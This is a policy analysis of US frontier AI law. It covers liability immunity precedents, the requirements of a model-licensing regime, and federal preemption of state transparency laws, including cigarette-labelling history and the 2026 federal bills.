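The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows how long a temporary limit on liability can last. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of the damage from a nuclear accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more coverage. Congress added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million. It meant the arrangement to last ten years while the industry became established, but extended it in 1965, 1975, 1988 and 2005, and again in 2024 by another 40 years, to the end of 2065.

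Opponents of the cap on nuclear liability also tried a ballot measure and a lawsuit. In 1976 California voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear plants unless the cap was lifted. A federal judge in North Carolina ruled the cap unconstitutional in 1977, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year.

Since 1975, Congress has improved the bargain by shifting the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners, who must now contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. Together with private insurance, the fund would provide about $16 billion for victims, whereas SB 3444 offered victims nothing comparable. Reactors also need a federal licence.

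Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It has no expiry date, so its supporters never have to win a renewal. An appeals court read it broadly the next year, and online companies built their businesses around that reading. In 2018 Congress removed the protection for some claims about sex trafficking. The EARN IT Act would have done the same for some claims about child sexual abuse material. It was introduced in 2020 and again in 2022, but it failed both times. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto. A 2024 draft bill to end the protection also failed, although the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the responsible House committee proposed it.

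An immunity is harder to undo than a gap in the law. Courts can fill a gap by applying old principles to new cases, but they cannot set aside a valid immunity. Companies that rely on an immunity have a strong motive to defend it because they would face new claims once it ended, while few future victims know they will be harmed. Immunity also prevents lawsuits that would reveal internal documents and help legislators learn what went wrong.

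These two famous cases may exaggerate the danger, because people tend to forget immunities that disappeared. Most American states once protected charities, including hospitals, from negligence suits, and from the 1940s onward courts in most of them dropped the rule. But judges had created that immunity and could abolish it. Only a legislature can repeal a statutory immunity, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional.

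### What a licence would need

An agency that licensed frontier models would need the power to refuse licences, tests that predict danger, and staff who understand those tests, at salaries the companies can't easily outbid. It would also need a legal standard that sets how much risk is too much, who must prove it, and how soon officials must decide. The agency would have to determine when an updated model needs a new licence.

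| Requirement | Already in the state laws | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; emergency agencies in California and Illinois | Power to refuse a release, and testing staff |
| Funding | New York and Illinois charge large developers for administration | Money for testing |
| Register of developers | In New York and Illinois, a disclosure statement before operating | Conditions that a model must meet |
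| Tests | Developers' own tests, with published summaries | Common tests and a pass mark |
| Legal standard | A definition of catastrophic risk | A limit on acceptable risk |

New York has built the most of what a licensing system would need. Its Department of Financial Services already licenses banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, so it knows how to examine applicants and reject them. Large AI developers must renew their disclosure statements with the department at least every two years. Illinois requires yearly renewal and charges $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file. To turn this registration into a licence, legislators would have to make approval depend on the model's safety and let the agency refuse it. That legal change would be short, but the tests and the safety standard would be much harder to write. Federal testers have a head start, because the Center for AI Standards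 and Innovation has agreements to examine models from five leading companies before release, according to CSIS.

Support for licensing fell before any state had a frontier AI law. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That was four months before Newsom signed SB 53, so copying that law cannot explain the reversal. A commercial race, a new administration hostile to regulation and fear of losing to China are more likely causes. Critics had suspected from the start that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, which is still a serious objection.

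The idea of licensing returned briefly in 2026. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that such models should go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe". The June executive order made the process voluntary, CSIS reports. But that month the federal government also used export controls to block non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, so officials already have some power over who can use a model.

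### The foreclosure argument, step by step

In its strongest form, the argument that early transparency laws shut out liability and licensing has four premises:

1. States that want a frontier AI law will copy the transparency-only text.
2. A state that has such a law will treat it as a substitute for liability or licensing.
3. Adding the stronger rules later will cost more than adopting them at the start.
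4. Without a text to copy, some states would have enacted the stronger rules.

If all four are true, copying has made liability and licensing less likely. Each has some support.

New York and Illinois copied California's text, as the first premise predicts. But three states are a small sample, Illinois added audits, and nine states without such a law still sued OpenAI. States that copy the text may also be those where a frontier AI law was easiest to pass, in which case they would be weak evidence about the rest.

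The laws do not have to be substitutes, since each preserves other remedies. Congress combined disclosure with liability in the Securities Act of 1933, and California extended AI liability two weeks after signing SB 53. Legislators may still treat one law as enough. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Scott Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. A governor could present the choice in the same way. In the privacy debates, lobbyists used existing state laws to argue against stronger bills.

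The premise about cost fits licensing better than liability, because the records that a transparency law requires make lawsuits easier to bring. Each state that requires only publication gives companies another reason to call a state that requires licenses an outlier. However, a future licensing agency could build on New York's new office, which would not exist without the law.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence. No state had enacted frontier AI liability or licensing before SB 53, and California's governor had vetoed the closest attempt. The release ban in New York's June 2025 bill is the best example of a stronger rule that was lost, but even that bill required no licence and gave victims no right to sue. The argument is therefore reasonably strong for a release ban in New York but weak for private lawsuits, which the state had not proposed.

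The argument that copying forecloses liability and licensing would be stronger if a legislature gave immunity to developers that comply with the copied text. The transparency laws define what a developer must publish and, in Illinois, how an auditor checks it. Both requirements could become conditions for a liability shield, much as SB 3444 proposed, and supporters could defend the shield as a fair exchange for a uniform rule. A legislature that wants liability or licensing now only has to pass a bill, but once a shield existed, it would first have to take that protection away from companies that had come to rely on it.

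## Federal preemption: minimum and maximum standards

Congress could replace the copied state laws with one national rule. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a minimum standard (a floor), which lets states be stricter, or a maximum standard (a ceiling), which does not. The 1996 securities act, for example, put a ceiling on state review of shares listed on national exchanges.

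The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois "has effectively become a national standard". That makes it an easy starting point for Congress, because the largest developers already plan to comply with it and might support a federal version if it barred states from setting stricter rules. No state could then improve the copied text on its own. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes using California's law this way because the law sets no minimum level of safety.

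### A state that wants audits

Suppose a state has copied California's law and now wants to add yearly outside audits. Suppose also that Congress has just passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but does not require audits.

If the federal law sets a minimum standard, a state legislature can add an audit requirement by an ordinary vote. Developers then follow the federal rules everywhere and hire an auditor for that state. Other states can look at the audits' costs and findings before deciding whether to require them too.

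If the federal law sets a maximum standard, a developer can ask a court to block the state's audit requirement and will probably win. The state might still be able to refuse to buy AI from companies that reject audits, because courts usually let a state choose its own suppliers. To require audits of companies that don't sell to it, the state would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

A ceiling can also be strict. The result for the state depends on what the federal law requires as well as on whether states may add to it:

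| Federal law | The state's audit requirement | A release ban the state wants later |
|---|---|---|
| Floor without audits | Valid | Valid |
| Ceiling without audits | Blocked | Blocked |
| Floor with audits | Valid if stricter, otherwise unnecessary | Valid |
| Ceiling with audits | Blocked, but federal audits replace it | Blocked |

When Congress does not say which it intends, courts ask whether a company can obey both laws, whether the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, and whether Congress meant federal law alone to govern the subject. In this example, a developer could easily publish a framework and also hire an auditor, so the state would have a good case.

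### State clauses that accept federal standards

All three state laws let developers meet certain state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the steps. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the statute's conditions. A developer declares that it will follow that standard, and the state then treats the developer as meeting the matching state duty. A developer that falls short of the federal standard violates state law. Because agencies can designate guidance, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against a developer that chose it.

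The federal standard must require incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. Illinois also demands equivalent audits. Suppose several possible federal rules define incidents as the states do and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but differ in other ways:

| Possible federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 30 days, no audits | Too weak | Too weak | Too weak |
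| Report within 10 days, no audits | Could qualify | Too weak | Too weak |
| Report within 72 hours, no audits | Could qualify | Could qualify | Too weak |
| Report within 72 hours, with equivalent audits | Could qualify | Could qualify | Could qualify |

If the federal standard is too weak, the agency should not designate it, and developers must still meet the state requirements. If a designated standard later becomes too weak, California and New York must revoke the designation, and Illinois must issue new guidance. New York also requires developers that use the federal route to send it a copy of each federal incident report when they file it.

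Illinois's clause covers the whole act, while California's and New York's cover only incident reporting. The broader coverage could be a weakness. The Illinois General Assembly lists incident reporting, audits and a similar approach to catastrophic risk as conditions for a qualifying federal standard, but does not mention whistleblower protection. A developer might argue that meeting a federal standard without such protection satisfies the whole Illinois act. The agency could answer that the developer complies only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so the point is unclear.

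None of these clauses can override an express federal ceiling. If Congress banned state audit requirements, Illinois's condition about equivalent audits would have no effect. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses may make courts less likely to find preemption when Congress has not mentioned it, because they reduce conflict between state and federal rules. They may also give Congress less reason to write a ceiling.

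Illinois legislators had a weaker option in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill that OpenAI first supported. It would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, so a weaker federal rule could have ended the state law.

A federal definition could also enter California's law through the law's yearly reviews. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Department of Technology must align the definitions it recommends with any federal ones, as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress copied the threshold of 10^26 operations, California would have a new reason to keep it, although the department could argue that a threshold that misses leading models defeats the law's purpose.

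### Cigarette warnings

The history of cigarette labels shows what can happen when a weak federal disclosure rule also sets the maximum that states can require. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission responded with a rule that would have required every packet and advertisement to warn that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. New York passed its own labelling law in 1965.

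Congress overrode both that year with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. Packets had to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which mentioned neither cancer nor death. The Act barred anyone from requiring a different health statement on packets or, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes.

As the restriction on advertising rules neared its end, federal agencies prepared new rules and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising. Congress then passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which strengthened the warning and banned cigarette commercials on radio and television. The Act also barred states, with no end date, from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. Because the earlier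 restriction was temporary, Congress had to reconsider the subject, but states ended up with less power over advertising than before.

Courts spent decades deciding which state-law claims remained. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette makers and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled in her family's case that the 1965 act did not bar lawsuits for damages. But it held that the 1969 act barred claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, because an award of damages can amount to a "requirement". Smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies and conspiracy to hide the dangers.

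In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's ban on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds. In 2008 it let smokers in Maine use a state consumer protection law to sue over the claim that "light" cigarettes delivered less tar and nicotine. The next year Congress loosened the ceiling, allowing states to restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content.

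States still got much of what they wanted by suing. In 1998, 46 of them settled with the largest cigarette makers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and using cartoon characters, which states would have struggled to ban by statute. A federal ceiling on disclosure can therefore leave room for liability, but only for claims its wording does not cover. A frontier AI ceiling written as broadly as the 1969 act could block a suit arguing that a developer should have published a clearer warning, but a suit over lies in the developer's safety framework would probably survive.

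### Orders, bills and drafts since December 2025

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so this one relies on federal lawsuits, funding and agency rules.

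The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. Transparency laws are more vulnerable to that objection than laws requiring reasonable care. States with laws on the department's list could lose some of their broadband funding.

The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have made disclosure the most that states could require, without a vote in Congress, although Congress has not clearly given the commission power over AI models. Despite these threats, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following spring.

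On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft borrowed California's revenue test and its casualty and damage figures, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its penalties were higher, at up to $1 million a day. It also covered whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a concept missing from the state laws.

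For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the three frontier laws, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum. The draft would not have preempted state laws on using or deploying models, and it probably would have spared ordinary negligence law, which does not specifically regulate AI development. A state might have defended a release ban as a rule about deployment, though developers would have contested this.

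Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. But PolicyRisk reports that a developer counts as "large" with only $50 million in revenue over the past three years if it has also spent at least $1 billion developing AI. That would cover a young company with a large training budget and few customers, which the states' revenue test misses.

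The FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. By contrast, an Illinois auditor checks only compliance. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that officials could adjust the thresholds by rule, which no state agency can do.

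The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model, or withdraw it, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Such orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would limit federal power as well as state power.

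The bill also bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. BillTrack50 lists transparency, auditing and incident reporting among the subjects covered, and consumer protection among those left to the states. This limit could reduce oversight of some companies. Suppose the company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has spent $4 billion developing AI over three years. It would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, but the verification duty starts at $10 billion of spending. Illinois would require it to undergo an audit from 2028. If the bill displaced that requirement, the company would not have to be audited.

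Senators were discussing still stronger rules by September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which describes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under the draft, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

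A power to block a release is closer to licensing than anything in the three state laws. But developers might not need permission for every model, much as drugmakers did not need explicit approval under the 1938 law.

The White House relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December the administration said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Voluntary commitments cannot preempt state law. A state agency could accept federal guidance based on them, but only if that guidance included incident reporting as strict as the state's.

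Trahan's revisions of 19 November would set a minimum federal standard and keep stronger state laws, as would the outline of another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The earlier draft and bill that Trahan sponsored with Obernolte limited what states could add.

### What a new Congress could change

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends then, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Cruz will no longer chair his committee, and Thune will no longer be majority leader. Trahan will be in the majority, which makes a federal minimum standard a more likely starting point for the next House bill.

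But Trump can veto a bill that keeps stronger state laws, and his 2025 order calls for preempting them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A bill would also usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so some Republicans would have to support it. A compromise could combine binding federal duties with a temporary ceiling on state standards, or limit the ceiling to subjects that the federal law regulates.

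| Proposal | What it adds to publishing duties | Stronger state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Independent verification and daily fines | Preempted for three years if they regulate development | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Verification of frameworks and emergency orders | No new obligations on catastrophic risk | In committee |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care and power to block releases | Overridden | No published text |
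| White House accord, September | Outside auditors, voluntarily | Unaffected | Signed, but not a law |
| Trahan's revisions and SAFE AI Act outline, November | Depends on final text | Kept | Proposals |

These proposals are evidence against lock-in in the strong sense. Three states had adopted or were adopting California's transparency design, yet members of Congress from both parties were considering audits, a duty of care and a power to block releases, all of which go further than requiring publication.

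The evidence is limited because none of the federal proposals has passed either house, and early drafts often go further than the final law, as those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act did. The template's details have also survived better than its transparency-only design, since the June draft reused the template's revenue and casualty figures and the FRONTIER Act kept its compute threshold.

A ceiling would lock in a weak design far more firmly than state copying has, but it could also lock in a strict one. If Congress required approval for every frontier model and the test turned out to be useless, no state could show that another approach worked better. A temporary ceiling would limit that damage, though Congress replaced its temporary restriction on cigarette advertising rules with a permanent one. Immunity from lawsuits would be especially hard to remove later, as it has been for nuclear power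 and under Section 230.

Illinois's audits start on 1 January 2028, so a federal ceiling that doesn't require audits, passed in 2027, could cancel them before any auditor has read a developer's unredacted files. A three-year ceiling that began in mid-2027 would last until mid-2030 and could prevent the first two years of audits. Other states would then lose the chance to learn whether adding audits to California's text works.
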